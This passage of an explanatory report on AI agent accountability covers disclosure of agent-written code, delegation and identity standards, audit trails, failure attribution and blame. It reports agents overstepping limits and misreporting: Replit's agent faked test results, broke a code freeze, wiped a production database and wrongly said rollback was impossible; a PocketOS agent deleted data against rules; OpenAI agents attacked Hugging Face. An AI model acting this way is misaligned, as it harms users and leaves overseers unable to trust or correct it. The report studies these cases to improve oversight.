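| Automation bot | 111,192 | 51.8% | −29.9 points |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

The gaps in the last column also take account of the size of the change, the tool and the month.

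Barrak and colleagues report that 12.3% of pull requests contain agent traces, after excluding those from bots and disclosed agents. Including disclosed agents raises the share to about 16%. Bots opened 32.9% of the pull requests that did not come from disclosed agents. The paper's introduction gives the bot share as 35.8%, which matches the result of excluding silent agents as well.

Growth has been rapid, which the averages don't show. Agents opened fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month before May 2025, but 8,057 in May 2026, or about 23% of that month's total. The number from disclosed agents has stayed between roughly 700 and 1,300 a month, so most of the growth has come from pull requests opened under other names.

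"Silent" is a slightly misleading label, because Barrak and colleagues could count these agents only by finding traces they left. A reviewer who opens the commits can find the same traces. Agents that leave no trace are counted as human, so the true number of agents is higher, and some pull requests in the human comparison group are the work of agents.

Maintainers merge agents' pull requests more often when the agent is silent, meaning the work appears under a developer's name, than when it is disclosed. Much of this difference comes from where the agents work. In repositories with silent-agent pull requests, maintainers also merge more of the human ones, 86.2% compared with 75.6% elsewhere. Within the same repository, they merge both kinds of agent pull request less often than human ones, and those from disclosed agents least often.

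Maintainers merged 86.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests when a developer submitted the work and 70.3% when the agent opened them itself. Maintainers may look harder at a change when they can see that an agent wrote it, but developers may also have checked the agent's work and thrown away the bad attempts before submitting it. For Claude, the rates were 88.3% and 89.8%, so disclosure doesn't always go with a lower rate. Barrak and colleagues also read 60 refused agent pull requests of the kinds that maintainers merged less often. Only four of the refusals explicitly concerned the fact that an agent had done the work, although 27 had no recorded reason.

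If disclosing an agent's involvement reduced the chance of a merge, developers would have a reason to remove traces of the agent, and attribution would get worse. Maintainers have little to gain from encouraging this. In 2,645 matched pairs of Terraform pull requests, agents introduced configurations associated with wasted resources in 10.4% of cases and humans in 10.3%. This is only one measure of quality, but it gives no reason to treat a human name as a sign of better work.

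A developer who submits an agent's code under their own name accepts responsibility for it. This is reasonable, but the name does not show whether the developer read the code. If the pull request names both the developer and the agent, the reviewer knows to ask the developer about the agent's work.

### Proposed standards for agent identity

South and colleagues propose a way to show that an agent is acting for a particular person. They build on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, in which a trusted service confirms a user's identity to other websites. The user logs in to that service, registers the agent there, and then authorises it. This involves three tokens:

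- The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token links the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. The user signs it.

A service that receives the delegation token can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a specific person, and that this person granted the necessary permission. The user's signature is the main advance over RFC 8693, because the service no longer has to rely on the login service's assertion that the person delegated anything.

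The signature proves that the person agreed to the terms in the token, so its value depends on how precise those terms are. If the retailer's engineer had signed "manage test servers", the signature would show little about whether the engineer had agreed to include the billing server. South and colleagues suggest letting people describe limits in ordinary language, having a language model turn them into exact rules, and asking the person to confirm the result. For the retailer, the exact rule could be a list of named machines. If the list included the billing server, the record would show that the engineer had accepted its inclusion. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work.

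Their proposal dates from January 2025, and standards bodies are still deciding what to adopt. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, has more proposals than it can easily handle. According to the minutes of a June meeting on OAuth (IETF, 2026), its members had submitted 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months, and seven of those were about how delegation itself should work. One participant had asked Claude to find and evaluate the drafts because there was "too much for one person to read".

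*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses some gaps in RFC 8693. The standard has no label to show whether a name belongs to a person, a service account or an agent, so the draft adds one. It also distinguishes the agent from the application it belongs to. Many systems treat the application's registration as the actor, which fails when one registration covers several agents. The draft was one person's proposal, due to expire on November 1, 2026, and McGuinness deliberately leaves each company to decide which agents may act for whom.

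Two other drafts address the lack of information about what the person wanted. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would include evidence of the user's consent. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would link a user's intent to the delegation, the authorisation and the final action. Either could help explain why the retailer's servers disappeared, if the systems along the chain adopted it.

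*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft with broader industry support, takes a more cautious approach by describing how to apply existing standards instead of inventing new ones. Its authors include employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta. A working group has adopted the draft and continues it under another name, according to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page. Some of the standards it relies on are unfinished. Notes from a July IETF meeting show that the format in which a program would prove its own identity still needed work, and the format's editors hoped to complete it before the next meeting.

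The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project to apply identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked the public about auditing agents and about non-repudiation, which means making it hard for a party to deny what it did. It had received more than 600 formal responses by November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the responsible NIST centre (NCCoE), still leaves open whether a demonstration would be the best next step.

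The retailer can connect its own records without waiting for any of this, because it controls the chat, the agent and the pipeline. Agreed standards matter more when a chain crosses into another company, which has to understand the names it receives and have some reason to trust them.

### Tracing an agent to another company

Even a perfect token helps only if the agent presents it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two companies had to combine separate pieces of evidence.

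Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems and began to reconstruct what had happened. It could see the hostile traffic and its effects, but it had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic as the company responsible and ask it to intervene. OpenAI separately discovered unusual activity inside an evaluation it was running. The attack was linked to OpenAI only when the two investigations connected.

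Chocron and colleagues think this split is typical. The victim sees the harmful actions, the accounts used and the network traffic. The company hosting the language model logs which customer account made each call, but it can't tell which of its many sessions matches the victim's report. The PocketOS deletion was easier to trace because the agent used a customer's token, which Railway could connect to a customer account. But the token didn't show that Cursor or Claude was involved, so Crane had to supply that information.

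OpenAI also ran both the model and the evaluation, so it could examine both once it knew about the attack. If a small company had run the agents on an OpenAI model, the investigators would have needed records from a third organisation.

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to make the connection. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference number in a support message. The agent passes the text to its language model, so the marker appears in the model company's logs. The authorised body then gives that company the marker and a narrow time window, and the company searches for the matching session and account.

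An attacker can put a program between the agent and the model to remove or reword suspicious text. Chocron and colleagues counter this by using information that the agent needs for its task as the marker, such as a particular combination of a web page's subject, layout and style, so that removing it would make the agent worse at its job. They report near-perfect detection with simple markers when nobody tries to evade them, and say that the subtler markers can still be detected after attempts to rewrite them.

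The method works only if the agent is still active and reads something the investigators control. The PocketOS deletion was over too quickly for anyone to plant a marker. The method also doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. Investigators need to know which model companies to ask, and those companies need to keep suitable logs and cooperate. In the Hugging Face case, a search of customer accounts would have found nothing if OpenAI kept the records of its internal evaluations elsewhere.

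Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already trace individual incidents through company records, payments and legal requests, but they expect agents to cause too many incidents for this to remain practical. Even a successful search leads only to an account, which may belong to a company where dozens of people can start an agent. Investigators would still need the company's own records to find out who started the agent involved.

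## What an audit trail can and cannot prove

Once an investigation reaches the company that ran the agent, it depends on that company's audit trail, the preserved records from which someone can reconstruct an action and the chain behind it. Most companies already have monitoring and ordinary logs, but these serve other purposes. Monitoring alerts engineers to a problem while they can still fix it. Ordinary logs help them find bugs, so a program can keep only a sample of events, or discard them after two weeks, with little harm. People usually need an audit trail later, when they disagree about what happened and one of them may want to hide it.

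Oswal and Cadeddu point out that in conventional logging, the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the evidence. They consider this adequate for debugging but not for settling a dispute.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, meaning that it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence. This is too strong if accountability is a duty to explain. A deployer that kept no records still has to explain what happened and why the records are missing, although nobody can check its explanation.

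### Five properties of a usable trail

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach: what the action was, the context in which it happened, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the trail:

- Action recoverability means that an auditor can reconstruct each relevant action. An entry that reads "delete called", without the server's identifier, covers the action but doesn't make it recoverable.
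- Lifecycle coverage means that the trail includes the stages around an action, such as refusals, retries, approvals and handovers. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent sends a reworded version. If only the second email is on record, the auditor can't tell that the agent may have been working around the check.
- Policy checkability means that a program can decide from the trail whether an action followed a stated rule.
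- Responsibility attribution means that the trail leads from the program that acted back to the person whose request started the chain.
- Evidence integrity means that a reader can detect later changes to the records.

A trail can have any four of these and lack the fifth. Nian and colleagues argue that other candidates either reduce to these five or, like privacy, limit how a company may collect evidence. They don't offer a formal proof, and their verdict doesn't obviously include the agent's reasons. People at the retailer would most want to know why the sub-agent treated 14 quiet days as disuse.

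### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The retailer requires a member of the platform team to approve any plan that contains a deletion. If the pipeline records the time of each approval but not the approver's name, the retailer could keep ten million entries and still be unable to show that members of the platform team approved the deletions.

Nian and colleagues state this formally. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to check a rule, and let *S* be the steps whose records could help. For each step *s*, let *R*(*s*) be the fields that the trail preserves. A program can decide the rule only if

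*F* ⊆ ⋃ *R*(*s*), taken over all *s* in *S*

If even one field in *F* appears in none of the sets *R*(*s*), it isn't in their union, so the condition fails and the program must return "undecidable" instead of "comply" or "violate". Adding more entries of the same kind doesn't help, because they all lack that field.

Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from how they define "decidable". Their condition is also slightly too strict. If the pipeline recorded that it skipped the approval gate, an auditor can tell that the deletion broke the rule without knowing anyone's name. But the pipeline has to record the skip, because a missing approval could mean either that nobody approved the deletion or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each stage may be needed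 to tell these apart.

The result covers only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. "Delete only unused servers" is not structural until someone defines "unused". A perfect trail would show that the retailer's chain met the approval rule, because a platform engineer approved the plan. People would still have to judge whether anyone should have deleted the billing server.

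### Rebuilding the test-server deletion

The retailer needs a shared identifier to connect its records. Suppose the chat software assigns the number T-482 to the engineer's message. The software around the agent then attaches that number to every later record, and the agent can't edit the number. The provider's log can include the pipeline's run number, which the run history links to T-482.

The trail should also contain a hash of the Terraform plan, stored with the approval. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Two different files will practically never have the same hash, so the stored hash shows which plan the engineer approved.

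| Record | What it should contain | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The message, the engineer's login and the time | What did the engineer ask for? |
| Handover to the sub-agent | The main agent's exact instructions | Did the main agent or the sub-agent choose 14 days? |
| Sub-agent's work | Its queries, the activity figures and the list it returned | Why did the billing server count as unused? |
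| Credentials | The role or token behind each call, with its scope and expiry but not the secret itself | Did each call use the access meant for this task? |
| Pull request | The proposed change | How did the list become a change to the configuration? |
| Plan | The saved file and its hash | What could the approver have seen? |
| Approval | The approver's login, the time and the plan's hash | Who allowed the deletions, and did they approve this plan? |
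| API calls | Five requests with server identifiers and results | Which machines did Terraform delete? |
| Effect | The servers that remain, and later failures of jobs that used the others | What did the company lose? |

Some of these records have partial substitutes. If the engineer's message is missing, the pull request may restate it in the agent's words. If the retailer loses its record of the API calls, the provider may still have one. But the handover to the sub-agent happened entirely within the deployer's software, so no outside company is likely to have a record of it.

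The record of an action's effect is the easiest to forget. All five deletions succeeded, and nothing looked wrong until the billing test failed to run on the first of the month. If the retailer kept its agents' logs for only two weeks, the sub-agent's list could have been gone by then.

Without the shared identifier, the nine records could be hard to connect even if they all survived. Investigators could try matching them by time, but they would be guessing if two agents were removing servers that afternoon.

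Even a complete audit trail is better evidence of what happened at each step than of what each step was based on. The sub-agent read the activity figures and then returned a list. It probably based the list on the figures, but the order of the two records doesn't prove that it did.

### Hash chains and signatures

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Call the entries *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and so on, and let H be the hash function.

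1. The logging program computes *h*₁ = H(*e*₁) and stores it with the first entry.
2. For the second entry, it computes *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂), so the second hash depends on both entries.
3. It continues in the same way, with *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃), so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. An auditor repeats the calculation and compares the results with the stored hashes.

If *e*₃ contains the sub-agent's 14-day threshold and somebody later changes it to 30 days, the auditor will calculate a different *h*₃ and a different value for every later hash.

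Somebody who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all the hashes, and the altered log will then pass the check. They could also cut off the last ten entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. To detect either change, someone outside their control needs a copy of the latest hash.

With digital signatures, the logging service signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can no longer produce a convincing replacement. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a scale from 0 to 3: no protection (0), a log that accepts only new entries (1), a hash chain (2), and signed records (3).

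Neither a hash chain nor a signature shows that an entry is true. If a sub-agent reports "no scheduled jobs found" without having looked, the logging program will hash and sign that false report. They also don't show that the log is complete. If the program never records an action, the chain links the entry before that action to the entry after it. Signing an old log won't reveal any changes made before the first signature.

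What a signed audit trail can prove also depends on who holds the private key. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company sells a signed ledger, concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could alter past records and sign them again. A customer who had exported an earlier copy could prove the change only after it was made. They also report fixing a fault in their exports, which must state whether the records for a period are complete. The software must now mark the records as not complete if it can't determine whether they are.

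Comparing the trail with a second record that someone else controls is a better test of completeness. If the provider logged five deletions and the retailer's trail contains four, the retailer has to explain the missing one. The comparison would also expose an agent that used a stray token, as at PocketOS, because the provider would have logged a deletion that matched no task. It can't check handovers between agents, because the provider never sees them.

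### Tests of auditing tools

Nian and colleagues support their position with results from three of their own tools. The first scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, rating 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. These findings describe security weaknesses and don't measure audit trails. The raw count may also be too high, since a later version of the scanner classified 615 of its 680 findings in another project, OpenClaw, as likely false positives.

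The second tool, Aegis, provides more direct evidence of how much checking and recording slow an agent down. It intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against written policies, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had assembled, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model often needs between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a weak reason not to keep records. Aegis recorded which program made each call and in which session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

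The third tool is meant to help establish responsibility when the logs are gone. It slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later examine the text and estimate which agent wrote each part. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned about 82% to 87% of tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces) to the right agent.

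After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the method's "agent-level attribution" was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the other methods scored well below that, which suggests that the measure is stricter than simple accuracy. The method also needs text. It might help identify which agent wrote the retailer's pull request, but a deletion command is too short to contain much of a pattern.

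Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all three tools and haven't demonstrated a complete audit of a single system. Their results show that recording tool calls is practical, but recovering lost records looks much less dependable.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

A long trail is tedious to read, so researchers have tried to get software to find the decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or almost half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

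Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for identifying the exact step. The agent is easier to identify because it may act many times in a run. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

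The highest step accuracies in 2026 vary widely with the type of failure:

| Test | Failures | Step accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 runs that failed on their own | 46.7% | CoLFA, given the correct answers to the tasks |
| TraceElephant | 220 runs that failed on their own | 33.3% | Rerunning the system from suspected steps, given the correct answers |
| LongRCA | 1,140 long runs, averaging 156 steps | 23.6% | CoLFA |
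| Who&When Pro | Runs in which researchers planted an error | 91.4% | ReCast |

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) searches backwards from the final result through handovers and repeated details, such as a number that appears in several steps. A language model then examines the steps this search selects. Using a more capable model made little difference. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method scored 46.2% on Who&When, slightly less than with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. But when Sonnet 5.5 was just given the whole log and asked to find the mistake, it identified the right step only 28.3% of the time.

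In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) got the 91.4% by training a program to recognise faulty steps from a language model's internal activity while the model reads a run. The same approach scored 45.4% and 33.3% on the two parts of Who&When, where nobody had planted the errors.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap. Its method, which ranks steps by the words and fragments of words they contain, scored 90.9% on planted errors and 27.1% on the natural failures in TraceElephant. Part of the difference may arise because the method had far fewer natural failures to train on. But it still found 86.8% of the planted errors after the researchers hid the words that carry most of the meaning. This suggests that planted errors differ from their surroundings in superficial ways that real mistakes may not share.

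A method for identifying the step that caused a failure can also score well because mistakes tend to occur in the same place. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a set of retail tasks in which agents often failed by leaving something out. A rule that always blamed the last step, regardless of what the steps contained, was right 96% of the time.

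Better records help more reliably. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a dataset that includes what each agent received as well as what it produced. The researchers' standard method found the step that caused the failure in about 30% of cases with the full records, but in only 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset, because it contains only the agents' outputs. These findings support keeping the main agent's exact instructions to the retailer's sub-agent.

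Chen and colleagues define the decisive step differently. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they assign the failure to that agent. At the retailer, the decisive step under Who&When's definition would be the sub-agent's choice of 14 days, because a better rule would have saved the billing server. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the main agent would be at fault if its job included checking the list. Both answers are reasonable, so a method's score partly measures whether it follows the dataset's definition. Both datasets also assign failures only to agents or their components, although the platform engineer had a chance to catch this one.

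These tools can still save an investigator time. On another set of 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues ranked the right step first in 37.5% of cases and among the top three in 77.8%. An investigator with 50 steps to read would do well to start with the top three, but shouldn't treat the top-ranked step as a finding of fault.

### The Replit deletion

Instead of examining an audit trail, a person can ask the agent what it did, as Jason Lemkin did in July 2025. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's agent. Replit also hosts the apps its customers build, so it was both the deployer and, from Lemkin's point of view, the infrastructure provider.

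Lemkin posted about the project on X as it progressed. He complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false test results. He later declared a code freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without his permission. About nine days into the project, he discovered that the agent had run a command that wiped the production database.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent answered that it had seen empty query results and "panicked instead of thinking". It admitted breaking his explicit instructions and said it had destroyed months of work. By its count, the database had held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It also told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

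Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and announced a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

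The Replit agent correctly reported that it had deleted the database, as Masad confirmed, but it was wrong about the rollback. Its claim about "months of work" was doubtful at best, since Lemkin had been using the agent for little more than a week. No log could show whether anything like panic had occurred.

People usually give weight to a confession because the speaker stands to lose something by confessing, but an agent has no job or money to lose. Developers also train models to be helpful and agreeable, so when an angry user asks why the agent ignored instructions, the agent is likely to apologize and agree that it did.

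The model's ability to describe its own workings is also limited. It produces a plausible explanation from the conversation, much as an outsider would. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described the standard method of carrying the one. The model's internal activity showed that one pathway had instead estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit.

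The PocketOS "confession" has the same weakness. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is some evidence that the rules had reached the model, but it doesn't show that the model considered them before sending the command. Railway's record of the request is much better evidence of the deletion.

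The guess about staging matters more, because it would mean the agent misunderstood what it was deleting. The best evidence for it would be text the agent wrote before the deletion, if Cursor kept it. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, that text could have influenced the deletion.

Even the reasoning a model writes before it acts can leave out what influenced the action. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the reasoning mentions every influence.

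An agent's explanation is therefore useful mainly as a lead. If the agent claims it relied on a file, an investigator can check whether it opened that file before acting. Lemkin recovered his data because he checked what the agent had told him.

### What full recording costs

Storing the text is usually affordable. A typical LongRCA run contains roughly 50,000 tokens, or about 200 kilobytes. Saving the model's full input at each of 156 steps could take about 16 megabytes, because each input repeats most of the previous one. A company with a thousand such runs a day would store about 16 gigabytes daily, or far less if it saved repeated text only once.

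Analysing the records can use many tokens. One method that reads a run step by step used 950,000 tokens per LongRCA run with one model and found the right step 7.6% of the time. CoLFA used about 22,000 tokens per run with the same model and found it 21.8% of the time.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a full trail may contain customers' data, passwords the agent came across, and every message employees sent the agent. Nian and colleagues accept that this can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, but they don't work out a solution.

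When an agent attempts an action that nobody has classified, Oswal and Cadeddu store the names of its parameters but not their values. The record might show that a command had a `server_id` field but not which server it named. This protects private data, but someone investigating a completed deletion would most need the missing value. Infrastructure identifiers are rarely sensitive, so the retailer could keep those in full, leave out passwords, and encrypt messages so that only a few people can read them. It could also store personal data outside the hash chain and put only a hash of it in the chain, so that it could erase the data when the law requires without breaking the chain.

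A deployer also has to decide what happens when the logging system fails. Requiring agents to stop whenever they can't write a record can turn a logging fault into an outage, but if they carry on, records may be missing for the period that matters most. It seems sensible to let agents keep reading but delay deletions until logging is restored.

The deployer also usually controls the records that could show its mistakes. In Lemkin's case, Replit held the agent's logs and the database, and a customer had no independent way to check the findings of Replit's investigation. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, which is difficult if they can't see the evidence. The deployer could regularly send customers signed copies of the records about their systems. Where this would reveal too much, it could send only the latest hash to an outside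 party, who could then detect later changes to the records without reading them.

An outside copy still can't contain what the deployer never recorded. Some laws require certain companies to keep logs, but in other cases people will have to decide what to infer from a gap. An accidental gap deserves some leniency, but a company that chose not to record its agents' deletions shouldn't benefit from the resulting doubt.

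## Dividing responsibility among several contributors

Even if the retailer's records survive in full and cover everything that led to the loss of the billing server, they don't show how to divide responsibility among the engineer who made the request, the platform team and the approver. This is partly because people use "responsible" to mean several different things.

### What people mean by "responsible"

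- Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. The sub-agent has it, and so would a flood that destroyed the same server.
- Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. The platform team had a duty to review deletions before anyone asked for one.
- Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit. It usually requires that a person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have acted differently.
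- Accountability is the duty to answer to someone else for one's conduct.

A person can have one of these without the others. The head of the platform team may have played no part in the deletion and deserve no blame for it, but still has to explain it to the finance department.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body entitled to an explanation from the actor. The forum must be able to ask questions, and the actor may face consequences. If a company publishes its own version of an incident but doesn't have to answer questions about it, it has provided information without being held to account.

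Bovens observed that different forums apply different standards to public officials, and the same holds at the retailer. Finance will ask what the deletion cost, while other engineers will ask whether the reviewer read the plan properly, so the same approval could satisfy one group and not the other.

### The but-for test and degrees of responsibility

Under the usual test, a contribution is causally responsible for a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose an agent destroys a database, and the loss required a bad command, a credential broad enough to permit it, and a provider that deletes data immediately. The PocketOS deletion happened in roughly this way. The database would have survived if any one of these had been absent, so all three meet the test.

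The but-for test gives a strange result when the contributions together are more than enough to cause the harm. Suppose a deletion can go ahead if either of two engineers approves it, and both do. Each approval would have been enough without the other, so neither passes the test, even though the deletion could not have happened without at least one of them.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by allowing other facts to change as well. Roughly, a contribution is a cause if it would have been decisive under some other set of circumstances. Its degree of responsibility is

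1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the contribution becomes decisive. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0.

They illustrate this with an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so *k* = 0 and each scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before a given voter's switch could change the result, so *k* = 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

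The same calculation works for the two infrastructure cases:

| Contribution | Other changes needed (*k*) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bad command | 0 | 1 |
| Broad credential | 0 | 1 |
| No delay on deletion | 0 | 1 |
| First of two approvals, either of which was enough | 1 (the second engineer refuses) | 1/2 |
| Second of two approvals, either of which was enough | 1 (the first engineer refuses) | 1/2 |

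If the company had required both approvals, each engineer alone could have stopped the deletion, and each would score 1. If any one of ten approvals had been enough and all ten engineers had approved, each would score 1/10.

### Why the scores don't settle blame

The scores for the command, the credential and the missing delay add up to 3, so nobody could use them as shares to split a repair bill. A careless approver's score also falls when more careless approvers are added, even though the first approver has been no more careful.

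The scores depend on what the investigator includes in the model. Chockler and Halpern describe Suzy and Billy both throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a simple model that records only who threw, Suzy and Billy each count as a cause and score 1/2. In a more detailed model that records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0 and Suzy can score 1. Similarly, an investigator who leaves backups out of the model of a database deletion will not assign a score to the person who should have made them.

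People also tend to single out whatever was unusual. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal, since normality is known to affect what people call a cause. A credential that has been too broad for two years may attract less attention than one bizarre command, even though both were decisive.

What a person knew also matters, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person would expect to have, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each believes that all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

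Suppose the retailer's platform engineer thought there was a 5% chance that somebody still needed one of the five servers, and the approval was decisive. The degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. If a careful reviewer would have remembered monthly jobs and put the chance at 30%, the figure rises to 0.3. Chockler and Halpern accept that the second figure may matter more in a legal dispute. They compare the situation to that of a doctor who didn't know about a drug's side effects but should have looked them up.

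Even this score leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. An engineer who deletes a server to stop an attack could have the same score as one who deletes it out of impatience. The scores are best used to find everyone whose conduct needs explaining, including people far from the final command. Each person's accountability depends on their role, what they should have known, and what else they could have done.

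### Many hands

Some arguments lead to the conclusion that nobody is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, with government officials in mind, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s. One version of the argument goes like this:

1. Many people each contributed a part of what caused the harm.
2. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it.
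3. No contributor knew about or controlled the whole.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm.

The retailer's case seems to fit, because the engineer didn't know about the 14-day rule, the approver didn't know how the sub-agent had chosen the servers, and the platform team didn't know about the request. The problem gets worse over time. Bovens writes that people often leave an organisation before their decisions take effect, so that its conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The person who wrote the agent's rules may have changed jobs months ago.

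Premise 2 is the weak point if it requires knowledge and control of the entire chain. The approver could have asked how anyone knew that the servers were unused, and refused to approve without an answer. That makes the approver responsible for the approval, whatever the others did. Thompson himself used the problem to argue for holding individual officials responsible, because blaming only the person at the top, or everyone equally, ignores what each person did.

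Responsibility is harder to divide when every contributor acts reasonably. In the earlier example of two agents that delete and recreate the same server, each agent and requester may have acted sensibly. But someone let both agents work on shared servers without deciding who would coordinate them. If nobody had that job, the manager who should have assigned it has to explain why.

Nissenbaum also warned that people blame the computer and treat bugs as inevitable. "The agent did it" is a newer way to blame the computer, and a more tempting excuse because the agent did choose the command.

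### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a different problem, which would exist even if only one person were involved:

1. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
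4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Premise 2 is true of today's agents. Nobody at the retailer could have predicted that the sub-agent would choose 14 days instead of 30. But people rarely need to predict the details of a harm to be responsible for it. Someone who leaves a dog alone with a roast chicken is responsible if the dog eats it, even if they couldn't have predicted when.

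The best reply to Matthias is therefore that predicting the type of harm is enough for responsibility. This reply works particularly well for infrastructure, because a deployer can list the operations that a credential allows, even though it can't list every plan an agent might make. If "delete database" is on the list, the deployer knows that the agent might delete a database and can remove that permission.

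This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. An agent may find another credential, or several individually harmless operations may combine to cause harm that no careful engineer would have expected. In those cases, perhaps nobody deserves moral blame, but someone can still be accountable for explaining the harm and preventing a repeat.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", worries that blame will go to the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the human operator in her comparison protects the reputation of the technology. Her argument has roughly these steps:

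1. When an automated system fails, people look for a human mistake.
2. They usually find the operator who was closest to the failure.
3. That operator often had little control over the system.
4. The operator therefore takes blame that belongs partly to those who designed and deployed the system.

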